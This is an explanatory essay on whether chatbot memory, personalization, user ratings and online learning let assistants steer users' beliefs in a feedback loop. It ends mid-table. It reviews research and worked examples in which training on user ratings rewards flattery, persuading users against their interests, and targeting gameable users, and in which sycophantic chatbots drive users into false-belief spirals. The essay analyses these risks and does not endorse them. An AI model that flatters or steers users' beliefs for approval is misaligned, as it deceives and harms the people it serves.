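# Which Chatbot Features Close a Feedback Loop over User Beliefs

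## What a feedback loop over beliefs needs

People use conversational assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to look things up, draft text and talk over decisions, and the answers sometimes change what users believe. Any such change is belief shaping, whether or not anyone intends it. A feedback loop over beliefs is a more specific process, a cycle in which a system observes what a person believes, acts on that belief, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action.

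Four features of assistants could supply parts of such a feedback loop. Persistent memory is information about a user that the product stores after a conversation and gives to the model in later ones. Cross-session personalization uses that information, or a profile or connected account, to tailor replies. User ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that people give to replies. Online learning updates a deployed model continually, or at short intervals, from users' reactions. Whether any of these features closes a loop depends on engineering details that are easy to confuse. The argument for why those details matter was originally about social media.

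### From perception and control to a four-part test

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, argued in his essay *What Worries Me About AI* (March 28, 2018) that a social network can manipulate its users' opinions because it has two powers at once. It records what people post, like and click, which reveals a good deal about what they think, and it controls what they read next. Pollsters already had the first power and newspaper editors the second, though editors had only a vague idea of each reader's mind. An algorithm with both can run an optimization loop on a person, in which it measures an opinion, shows some content, measures again, and keeps adjusting the content until the person holds the opinion the operator wants. For instance, the network can show a user's post to people who will applaud it if the operator favors the view, or to people who will attack it if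 the operator dislikes the view. Chollet recommended giving AI to users as a tool for running their own lives, and no longer using it to manipulate them.

This is an argument about what a combination of powers permits. It doesn't measure whether any company has used them that way. It also leans heavily on the words "keep adjusting", which are easy to skip over, because perceiving people and influencing them already sounds alarming enough. Spelled out, the argument gives a test with four parts:

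1. The system observes the belief, or something that reveals it.
2. It acts on the belief.
3. It sees the result.
4. It selects its next action by that result.

The loop is closed when all four conditions hold, meaning that the result of one action influences the next. It is open if the return path from result to action is missing.

The first two parts are less simple than they look. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe an AI system and its users as coupled dynamical systems, meaning that each one's output is the other's input. A user has an internal state *x*, which changes at every step according to

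x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) ),

where *u* is what the user receives from the system and *w* is everything else going on in the user's life. What the user emits is a second quantity, *y*, which depends on the same three things. A belief belongs to *x*, and the system only ever receives *y*: a click, a rating, a sentence. Someone who types "fine, you're right" may have changed their mind or may just want to end the conversation. The coupling also has to be real. Dean and colleagues count a model as trivial if the system's output does nothing to the user's internal state, and a chatbot whose replies leave beliefs where they were would fail the second part of the test in the same way, however closely it tracked them.

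### How adaptation can stop short

Adaptation means fitting a reply to what is known about the user, without selecting replies for their effect on the user. It can satisfy the first three parts of a feedback loop without the rest. Suppose a user tells an assistant that renting is always a waste of money, and the assistant explains the costs of a mortgage in terms suited to someone with that opinion. The user writes back, now less sure, and asks how property tax works, and the assistant explains it. The assistant had information about the user's belief, acted on it, and received a report of the change. But it would have explained property tax the same way if the user had written back more convinced, so the change had no effect on its reply.

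A system can receive a result without using it well, even when the result is clear. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested language models on revising texts against constraints that a program could check, so the feedback on each draft was correct and complete. Models still differed widely in how they used it, and the differences did not correspond to model size. The paper separates observing an error, turning the feedback into an effective action, and reliably completing the loop. Its tasks did not involve persuasion, and feedback about a belief is much less clear than feedback about a word count. If anything, this makes the gap between the third part of the loop (receiving a result) and the fourth (using it) wider for beliefs.

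An invented example puts numbers on the difference. A user suspects that a coworker is taking credit for their work, and holds this belief with a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Every reply from an assistant also sits somewhere on the scale, depending on how likely it makes the suspicion sound. After each exchange the belief moves a tenth of the way toward the reply:

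new belief = old belief + 0.1 × (reply − old belief).

Suppose a user who initially gives a claim a probability of 0.6 could talk to any of three assistants. The first expresses a probability of 0.5 in every reply, whatever the user believes. The second reads the user's opening message and expresses a probability 0.2 higher, 0.8, in every reply. The third expresses a probability 0.2 above the user's current belief in each reply.

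| Exchanges | Replies always at 0.5 | Replies fixed at 0.8 after the first message | Replies always 0.2 above the current belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The second assistant adapts to the user and moves the belief a fair amount, but its loop is open after the first message because later changes in the belief don't affect its replies. The belief can approach but never pass 0.8. The third assistant's loop is closed, since each reply raises the belief and the raised belief sets the position of the next reply. The gap between belief and reply stays the same, so the belief rises by 0.02 with each exchange and reaches 0.80 after ten. The replies are then at the top of the scale, so the gap starts to shrink and the belief rises toward certainty more slowly.

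The rate of one tenth and the user's passivity are both made up. Real people remember why they thought what they thought. Suppose the belief is also pulled back toward the original 0.6 at every step, at the same rate of one tenth. The third assistant then moves the user to 0.73 after ten exchanges instead of 0.80, and never past 0.80 however long the conversation runs. So a closed loop doesn't have to run away, and how far the belief moves depends on what else is holding it in place.

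That pull toward an original opinion comes from a published model of the same family, in Rossi, Polderman and Frasca's *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018). A simulated reader has an opinion between −1 and 1 and sees a stream of headlines, each wholly for (+1) or wholly against (−1). The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the latest headline. The reader is more likely to click on headlines that agree with their current opinion. A recommender counts the clicks and, 95 percent of the time, shows the side with the higher click rate so far.

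In one of their settings, the initial opinion is 0.30 and the three weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. If headlines are chosen at random, so that the reader's clicks don't affect them, the long-run average opinion is 0.15 by their formulas. With the recommender running, it settles around 0.60 if positive headlines come to dominate and around −0.30 if negative ones do. Either can happen to the same reader, depending on chance variation in the clicks. The share of headlines clicked also rises, from half to about 77 percent in the positive case and 64 percent in the negative case.

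The simulated reader absorbs every headline equally, clicked or not, so the extra movement in either direction comes entirely from the recommender's choices. The recommender has no target opinion and stores only click counts. It still closes a feedback loop over the reader's opinion, because clicks depend on that opinion and the headlines it selects change it. The simulated readers are very simple, but they are enough to show that a belief can move without anyone intending it to.

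### A fixed rule and the process that made it

Rossi and colleagues' recommender optimizes a measured score by selecting headlines to increase the number of clicks. The third assistant in the invented example has no score to optimize. Its rule could simply be a habit of agreeing with people in slightly stronger terms than they used. Both loops are closed, which raises the questions of where such a habit might come from and what would stop it.

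*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions came to have different effects. A thermostat closes a feedback loop over room temperature, but it isn't an agent by this definition because its rule never changes. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The paper makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because it no longer adapts once frozen.

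If users started to find the overagreeing assistant's exaggeration creepy, and each reply began to push their belief down, an assistant with a fixed habit would keep exaggerating. A company that trains on its users' reactions, however, would sooner or later release a version with a different habit. The fourth part of the test therefore has to be applied both to the model in the conversation and to the process that produces the model, and the results can differ.

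### What a chatbot is made of

A chatbot is built around a language model, which consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers also called parameters. Training sets the weights, and they determine which words are likely to follow a given text. They also store the facts and habits that the model picked up in training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, calls this parametric memory. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, however long the user argues with the chatbot.

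The context window does change. It is all the text the model can draw on when it produces a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The product sends the whole window through the model again at every turn, so the tenth reply can take account of the second message. Anthropic's lesson gives the limit for its flagship models as up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation approaches the limit, the app has the model summarize it and continues from the summary.

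When a new conversation starts, the context window contains only what the product has put there. With a memory store, that includes notes from earlier conversations. In Anthropic's illustration, a user mentions a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the product inserts the note before the user's first message. The model's weights are the same on both days, and it receives the remembered preference as text in the context window.

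Changing the weights takes another round of training. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post written after it withdrew a ChatGPT update. The company first trains a model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score the responses, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether responses are correct, safe and liked by users. How much each one counts affects how the finished model behaves. Before a release, the company also runs A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

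All this happens in batches. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after launch. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, describe training a system and then freezing it as the standard practice across reinforcement learning, and say that most language model providers release new models every few months. They cite Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, as an exception, because its makers train it on users' reactions and release new versions throughout the day. They argue for much more of this continual training. One reason they give is that a deployed system changes its own surroundings, as when a recommender's suggestions alter what its users prefer, so a frozen system falls out of date. This is a concern for beliefs, because faster training could mean that a chatbot learns sooner from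 users whose beliefs it has already changed.

### Three places for a loop

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, distinguish three processes in a chatbot: adapting within the current context, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters. Through each process, the result of one reply could affect a later one.

Within a single conversation, the return path is the context window, which carries the user's answer to one reply into the next within seconds. A chatbot has an advantage over a news feed here because users tell it what they think in whole sentences, and it can ask for more. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a system as closed-loop when it receives a new observation at every step and adjusts its actions in response. Researchers who build software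 agents routinely use the term this way, and it doesn't require any change to the model's weights. The return path may still carry nothing that matters, as with the question about property tax. The model's training and instructions determine whether its next reply depends on how the last one affected the user's belief, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Across one user's sessions, the feedback path runs through the memory store, and the store's role depends on what its notes contain. A note that the user is a nurse who prefers short answers records an observation, and later replies can adapt to it. A note that the user came to agree after the assistant brought up money would record a result, and a model could use it to choose its next argument. (Both notes are invented.) Memory takes part in steps three and four only if it stores the second kind of note. Li and colleagues note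 that the store can keep a mistaken assumption as easily as a useful preference, so a wrong guess about someone in March can still shape the advice they get in June.

The third place is training, where the loop runs across all users. Many people react to replies, the company turns some of those reactions into a reward signal or a release decision, and the next version answers everyone differently. This loop is slow. One person's rating has little effect, and the replies it changes mostly go to other people. But the fourth part of the four-part test is easiest to recognize here, because the training procedure is designed to select outputs by a score. Employees also do some of the selecting when they use an A/B test to choose which version to ship, so the "system" in the test sometimes has to include the company.

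This training varies in how much it uses live reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper proposing to train models directly on users' conversations, describes current conversational models as aligned with feedback that experts prepared beforehand. That overgeneralizes a little, since OpenAI's post lists users' reactions among its signals. One method in the paper would score replies with a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account, which would connect the second place for a loop to the third.

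A slower route needs no ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes models that learn beliefs from human writing, repeat them to users, and absorb them again when users' later writing becomes training data. It conjectures that this loop entrenches people's existing beliefs and may lock in false ones. The paper supports the idea with a formal model but leaves open how strongly other forces, such as people using chatbots to explore unfamiliar ideas, counteract this effect.

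*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) found, in a model of recommenders, that individuals' opinions could shift a great deal while the distribution of opinion across the population stayed the same. Comparing population surveys from before and after would miss these shifts, so detecting such a feedback loop requires following the same people over time.

### Belief change and harm

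A closed loop isn't bad in itself. A good math tutor asks a pupil to add two fractions, notices that the pupil has added the denominators, draws a pizza to explain, sees that it hasn't helped, and tries a number line. This meets all four parts of the test. If the tutor ignored the results and kept drawing pizzas, the loop would be open and the pupil would stay confused.

Li and colleagues make a similar point about advice, which people often seek in order to change their minds. In their account, persuasion becomes manipulation when it exploits a vulnerability or conceals its purpose in a way that undermines the person's own choice. They also argue that anyone who alleges harm should first specify the adverse outcome and then examine whether the AI contributed to it. The four-part test does neither. In the invented example, the closed loop raised the user's suspicion from 0.6 to 0.80, which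 brought the user closer to the truth if the coworker was taking the credit. But the assistant's rule would have produced the same 0.80 if the coworker had done nothing.

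## Three views on whether chatbots close the loop

There are three main views on whether chatbots close a feedback loop over users' beliefs. The incentive view is that training closes the loop, because a system trained to raise a score can raise it by influencing whoever gives the score. The open-loop view is that current assistants lack the return path, because users' reactions reach the model late, carry little information and are mixed with many other signals. The mutual reinforcement view is that an agreeable model and a user who keeps talking to it are enough to close the loop, even without a training signal at the time. These views overlap, and some researchers who argue for one also provide support for another.

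### Why a score can reward influence

A reinforcement learning system scored by a person can raise its score by producing better outputs or by changing the person so that they score more generously. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward. An event qualifies if the system can cause it and it increases the reward the system observes. Changing a chatbot user's belief can meet both conditions, since replies affect beliefs and beliefs affect ratings.

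The word "goal" is a little misleading here, because the definition describes which behavior scores highest and doesn't require the system to want anything. Training could arrive at that behavior by trial and error, and Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a system would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the idea into a test that works on a drawing. A causal influence diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its score and others for things in the world, with arrows for what affects what. In their example, a recommender decides which posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinions, the opinions affect clicks, and clicks are the score. They prove that a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable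 to the score. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing posts, there are some posts *d* for which

E[ U(O_d) ] ≠ E[ U ].

Here *U* is the score and *O_d* is the opinion the user would hold after seeing *d*. The left side changes only the opinion. If that changes the expected score, the system has an incentive to control the opinion. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up emotion could raise the click rate. The same diagram describes a chatbot if "posts" is replaced with "replies" and "clicks" with "ratings".

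Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes an arrow from the diagram, and with it the incentive, because changing the user's opinions cannot increase the recommender's reward. The absence of a path rules out an incentive, but the presence of one shows only that an incentive could exist, not that it does or how strong it is. A chatbot whose users rated it almost entirely on spelling could have the same diagram as one whose users rated it on whether it agreed with them.

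### When the scorer changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added quantities to the argument. Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume a single, fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything the system might do. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can earn a different score later. If the person scores each step as they are at that step, the total is

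R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

where *a* is the action at each step.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes them and scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is +100 after three steps and +800 after ten. A system that maximizes this total will therefore convert Bob whenever its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up his scores, is longer than two. Bob's initial objection counts in full, but his later scores outweigh it.

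They also prove a more general version for a simplified world with two cognitive states and no way back from the second to the first. If the average score per step in the second state is higher than the best average available in the first, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. A larger initial loss in score only means the horizon has to be longer.

Scoring everything by what the person thought at the start would prevent some unwanted influence, but it can also reward an assistant for keeping the person's views fixed, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In one of their invented examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, and she ends up content with fast food. Scoring by her original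 views would rule that out. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the same rule rewards keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each can either reward unwanted influence or be so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action, so they see the problem as more than companies picking a bad metric.

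### The user as both audience and judge

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies the incentive argument to thumbs-up ratings. Companies have long trained chatbots on the judgments of paid annotators. The model usually has no information about which annotator will judge a reply, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't fit them to one person. A user, by contrast, may write several paragraphs about their job, marriage and fears and then rate the answer.

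This matters most for gameable users, people who can be led to give good ratings by harmful or misleading replies. If a model can recognize them from context, it gets the highest total score by treating them differently from everyone else. Williams and colleagues say ratings might go wrong because people like validation, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot has done, such as whether a booking went through. Since the root cause is imperfect feedback, they expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. They tested the argument on simulated users, but its logic doesn't depend on that setup.

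They also say a company might train on these ratings anyway because the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and training on users' reactions could make the product more personal. They think memory could make the problem worse, because training on a user's ratings might produce harmful behavior that appears only with that user's profile.

### Two turns, three strategies

How much the incentive matters depends on which ratings training adds up. Suppose a user with savings in an index fund asks an assistant whether to do anything about a falling market. The assistant gives the honest but dull answer, which is to leave the money alone, and the user rates it 0.6 out of 1. The next day the user asks again, gets the same advice and rates it 0.6 again.

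Suppose instead that the assistant argues that markets reward people who watch them closely. The user finds this pushy and rates it 0.5, but comes to believe it, and the next day gives 0.9 to a long analysis of which shares to buy. Training on single turns favors honesty, which earns 0.6 at the first reply rather than 0.5, while training on the sum favors shaping the belief, which earns 1.4 rather than 1.2.

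The second rating doesn't have to count in full for this to happen. If training multiplies it by a weight *g*, shaping wins when

0.5 + 0.9g > 0.6 + 0.6g,

which is true for any *g* above one third. On the other hand, the persuasion has to work often enough. If users who aren't persuaded stay irritated and give 0.5 again, then even at full weight the assistant has to succeed more than half the time to beat honesty.

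Single-turn training isn't quite as safe as it looks here. It judges each reply on its own, so it can still teach a chatbot to offer share tips to people who already believe in them, if those people rate the tips above honest advice. Similarly, a system with a one-step horizon won't start showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it will keep showing them to him if something else has already converted him.

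Flattery adds a further complication because it can get a high rating without a second turn. Suppose the assistant tells the user that worrying about the market shows better instincts than most investors have. The user rates this reply 0.8, acts on those instincts, loses money, and rates the next reply 0.3. The flattery also shapes a belief, in this case the user's belief about their own judgment.

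| Strategy | First rating | Second rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Persuading the user to trade | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

When the options are honesty, flattery and persuasion, training on the first rating selects flattery and training on the sum of the ratings selects persuasion. The numbers are made up to produce this result, but Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommenders. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a longer horizon discourages it, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may also reward slower strategies, such as building an addictive habit. Carroll and colleagues treat sycophancy in chatbots (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) as influence that is rewarded within a single step.

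It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session, which looks like a one-step decision. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the predictor's choices converge on those of a system that plans over the whole session. They add that real platforms are messier than the proof assumes.

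Something similar might happen with a chatbot if the company chooses between versions by how often users come back. Unlike a thumbs-up, which rates one reply, a return visit can depend on weeks of replies. The proof doesn't cover this case, though, and a company that compares a handful of versions selects much less strongly than an algorithm that scores every reply.

### Why present assistants may lack the loop

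The open-loop view starts from the fact that an incentive has no effect until some process acts on it. Several of its best arguments come from researchers who worry about the incentive.

A model's weights stay fixed between releases, so a rating such as the investor's 0.9 can only affect a later version. By then, the investor may have sold the shares and forgotten the conversation. Even Li and colleagues, who are concerned about harms that build up over repeated use, don't assume that every assistant updates its weights from each conversation.

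Carroll and colleagues also note that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its replies, generally optimizes the score of the next response rather than the whole conversation. In 2024 they described training on users' ratings of every turn as "not currently known to be common practice". That description is now somewhat dated, since OpenAI's 2025 account of its training includes whether users like a reply. Williams and colleagues optimized over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attributed to unstable training. This suggests that long-range influence was hard to train with their methods, but it doesn't rule out that such influence would increase reward.

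Carroll and colleagues point out that when annotators judge conversations they took no part in, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, not the person in the conversation. Slowly persuading someone to trade shares doesn't improve the rating from an annotator who still thinks it's a bad idea. This only partly protects users, because a reply that flatters annotators may well flatter users too.

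Users' ratings carry little information. A thumbs-up doesn't record what the person believed before or after the reply, or whether they just liked the formatting. Training then pools it with ratings from many other people, whose beliefs and preferences differ. It is hard to see how a model could learn to steer one person's opinion from these pooled ratings.

This argument for the open-loop view is weaker than it seems, though it is probably the most intuitive one. The simulated recommender of Rossi and colleagues stored only click counts and still changed its reader's opinion. Pooling data across users doesn't prove that the loop is open either. Carroll and colleagues show that if the conversation reveals a person's cognitive state, and people in the same state react in the same way, then a model can learn from other users how to influence a new one. When these strong assumptions fail, training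 optimizes an arbitrary mixture of different people's judgments, which Carroll and colleagues still expect to reward some unwanted influence.

Companies also say that they optimize for more than approval, and OpenAI's mix of reward signals includes correctness and safety. In the example about the falling market, suppose that a second signal scores accuracy. Honest advice gets 1 on both days and the persuasive replies get 0.5. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, persuasion wins only when

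1.4w + 1.0(1 − w) > 1.2w + 2.0(1 − w),

so ratings would have to make up more than five sixths of the reward. But if the persuasion is subtle enough to score 0.95 for accuracy on both days, the threshold falls to one third. The other signals protect users only as far as they detect the problem, and a company's list of signals doesn't reveal how much each one counts. OpenAI's A/B tests also give approval a second way to affect the product.

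Finally, tailoring may not add much persuasive power. If an argument works about equally well on everyone, observing a particular user's beliefs does little to help a system persuade that user. Li and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which a personalized version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was highly persuasive compared with human opponents, but they caution that the experiment doesn't establish a separate effect of personalization.

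Someone can accept all of this and still think that chatbots change a great many beliefs. A persuasive answer shapes beliefs with an open loop, as a newspaper editorial does, if it would have been the same whatever the user said next. The open-loop view also depends on current engineering. Most of these arguments would weaken if a company trained on whole conversations, gave users' ratings more weight and released a new version every day, even if people formed beliefs the same way.

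### Reinforcement without an optimizer

The incentive and open-loop views both concern a possible return path through training, but in *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) look for one in the conversation. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The researchers propose bidirectional belief amplification, in which a user's biases and a chatbot's tendencies strengthen each other.

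The loop begins with training. The people who score replies tend to prefer ones that confirm what they already think, so the model becomes agreeable. When a user brings it a suspicion, perhaps that colleagues are plotting against them, it responds with fluent, confident support. The user becomes more convinced and says so. That message enters the context window, and the next reply starts from the stronger belief.

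In this account, optimization acts only before the conversation, when it gives the model its habits. During the conversation, nothing has to select replies for their effect on the user. Similarly, a fixed rule was enough to close the loop in the earlier hypothetical example of an assistant that always expressed slightly more confidence than the user.

In that simple model, a chatbot that repeated the user's opinion at exactly the same strength wouldn't change the belief at all. Dohnány and colleagues give a reason it might in real life. The user's own interpretation comes back looking like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. People usually know when they are agreeing with themselves, but this is harder to notice with a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues also report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

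The process can also strengthen the belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands. Someone who believes this may talk to the chatbot more and to other people less, and so lose contact with anyone who would question the suspicion. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greater for people who are isolated or who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do.

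Two of the authors have seen similar dynamics in patients at UK mental health clinics. They acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to establish from reports like these, because a person who is becoming unwell may also start using a chatbot more. The team found mutual reinforcement in simulations, but these can't show how a human would react because one chatbot played the user. They write that "many aspects of our proposal are speculative" and that nobody knows how common the process is.

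Li and colleagues similarly argue that conversation might strengthen feedback loops already familiar from social media. They call this feedback-loop tightening, meaning that observing a user, adapting to them and influencing them again become more closely connected. A news feed has to choose among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new justification in response to an objection the user has just raised. It can also use what the user says explicitly, such as why a suggestion was unwelcome, which may help it give better advice or may show where the user is vulnerable. With persistent memory, this process can continue in later sessions. Since people use one assistant for work, shopping and relationships, a guess it makes about them in one area can affect its advice in another.

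They call the tightening "a hypothesis about design affordances", meaning a claim about what the design makes possible. They haven't compared the size of the effect with that of a feed. They also borrow a caution from media research about spirals in which people's views influence what they choose to read, and the reading then influences their views. These spirals don't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them.

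If the incentive view is right and training on ratings closes the loop, a company can open it by no longer training on them. But if an agreeable model and a receptive user are enough, the loop stays closed even then, until someone changes the model's behavior or the user hears from somebody else.

### Five questions that divide the views

1. **Does conversation alone suffice?** On the mutual reinforcement view, a model with fixed weights, no memory and no ratings can still drive a belief upward over a long exchange. This would be wrong if its replies didn't depend on the user's changing belief, or if people mostly discounted agreement from a chatbot.

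2. **What does memory add?** A stored profile could let a model recognize gameable users, or let a spiral resume where it stopped the night before, if its notes record anything that revealing.

3. **Does personalization move people?** The incentive argument is more worrying if fitting a reply to one person's beliefs makes it much more persuasive. If a generic argument does nearly as well, a system gains little by observing anyone in particular, though it may still persuade many people.

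4. **What do ratings reward?** Users might give their thumbs-up to accurate answers, to agreement, or to a pleasant tone. The incentive view needs ratings to rise when a reply shapes beliefs or flatters, and it needs training to give those ratings enough weight to outdo the signals for accuracy and safety.

5. **How fast do reactions reach the model?** With months between releases, a company has time to notice a bad habit before training on the reactions to it, and any one user's beliefs have moved on. With several updates a day, a model could learn from people whose beliefs it had changed that morning.

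## How beliefs can escalate within one conversation

The effect a chatbot can have on a user's belief within a single conversation is the baseline. Memory, personalization, ratings and online learning matter only for what they add to that effect.

### How agreement builds on itself

Suppose a woman writes that she thinks her sister left her out of the family group chat on purpose. An agreeable model, which has only her account, explains why relatives exclude each other and why it hurts. Nothing new has happened in the family, but in her next message she drops the "I think" and mentions two birthdays that now look suspicious too. The model's next reply treats the sister as hostile.

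In Dohnány and colleagues' account, two human biases contribute to this escalation. People favor information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason toward conclusions that comfort them (motivated reasoning). Chatbots are agreeable and give way too easily when challenged, so one that first questions the woman's suspicion may stop once she objects.

The team simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying social event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The researchers found mutual reinforcement, but they had written the personas into the instructions, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would behave like the worst of them.

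### A spiral without human bias

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, took the human biases out. Their simulated user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability in light of evidence. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

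1. The user voices one of the two claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one supports the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false claim with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot mentions a fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever most strengthens the claim she just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
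4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot always reports a random true fact.

On that assumption, a reply in favor of the false claim is 1.5 times as likely in a world where the claim is true (3/5 against 2/5). Each such reply therefore changes her odds on the false claim by

new odds = old odds × 1.5,

and each reply against it divides the odds by 1.5. A surplus of twelve supporting replies takes her from 50 percent to just over 99 percent, the level at which Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as catastrophic.

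If *p* is her current belief in the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

πp + 0.4(1 − π).

The *p* in the first term is the feedback loop. When half the replies are sycophantic and she is undecided, the chance is 0.45, so the conversation tends to lead her toward the truth. If a run of bad luck takes her belief to 0.7, the chance becomes 0.55 and the conversation tends to lead her further away. The tipping point is at 0.6. Simple algebra gives the tipping points for other settings, including a chatbot that may choose among true facts but never invent one:

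| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if it can only select true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They became more common as sycophancy rose, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users ended up convinced of a false claim. Even 10 percent sycophancy produced significantly more spirals than none, because a little agreement makes an unlucky run more likely to continue, though there is no tipping point at that level. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them.

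One of their controls tests the loop directly by replacing the sycophantic replies with random ones, which were just as likely to be invented but didn't depend on what the user had said. Some users still spiraled, because false information is misleading either way. But there were significantly fewer spirals at every level above zero, and the only difference was that the user's belief no longer affected the reply.

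Spirals became much rarer when the user knew that chatbots can be sycophantic. In this version, she starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is, and uses its replies to estimate both its degree of sycophancy, π, and which claim is true. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less common once π reached about 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to detect. A chatbot that only selected true facts was more dangerous to this user than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. Real people may also struggle to notice subtle sycophancy. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which people often recognized heavy flattery, but many found a chatbot more authentic when it subtly moved toward their opinion.

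Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper bound on how well humans could resist. That seems too strong, because her only source of information is the chatbot and she reads a hundred replies. Someone who loses interest after ten replies, or asks a pharmacist, may do better without being more rational.

### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyzed a chatbot that produces examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user states. They prove that a Bayesian user who takes these examples as independent evidence gets no closer to the truth on average:

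E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀).

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d₀* is what the user knew at the start and *d₁* is the chatbot's example. Individual users' beliefs do change, though. If 100 people each give one explanation a probability of 0.3 and its rival 0.7, then after enough rounds about 30 of them will be nearly certain of the first and 70 of the second. The average probability given to the first explanation is still 0.3, but almost nobody is unsure anymore, even though none of them has learned anything.

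They then tried a version of this on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
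|---|---|---|
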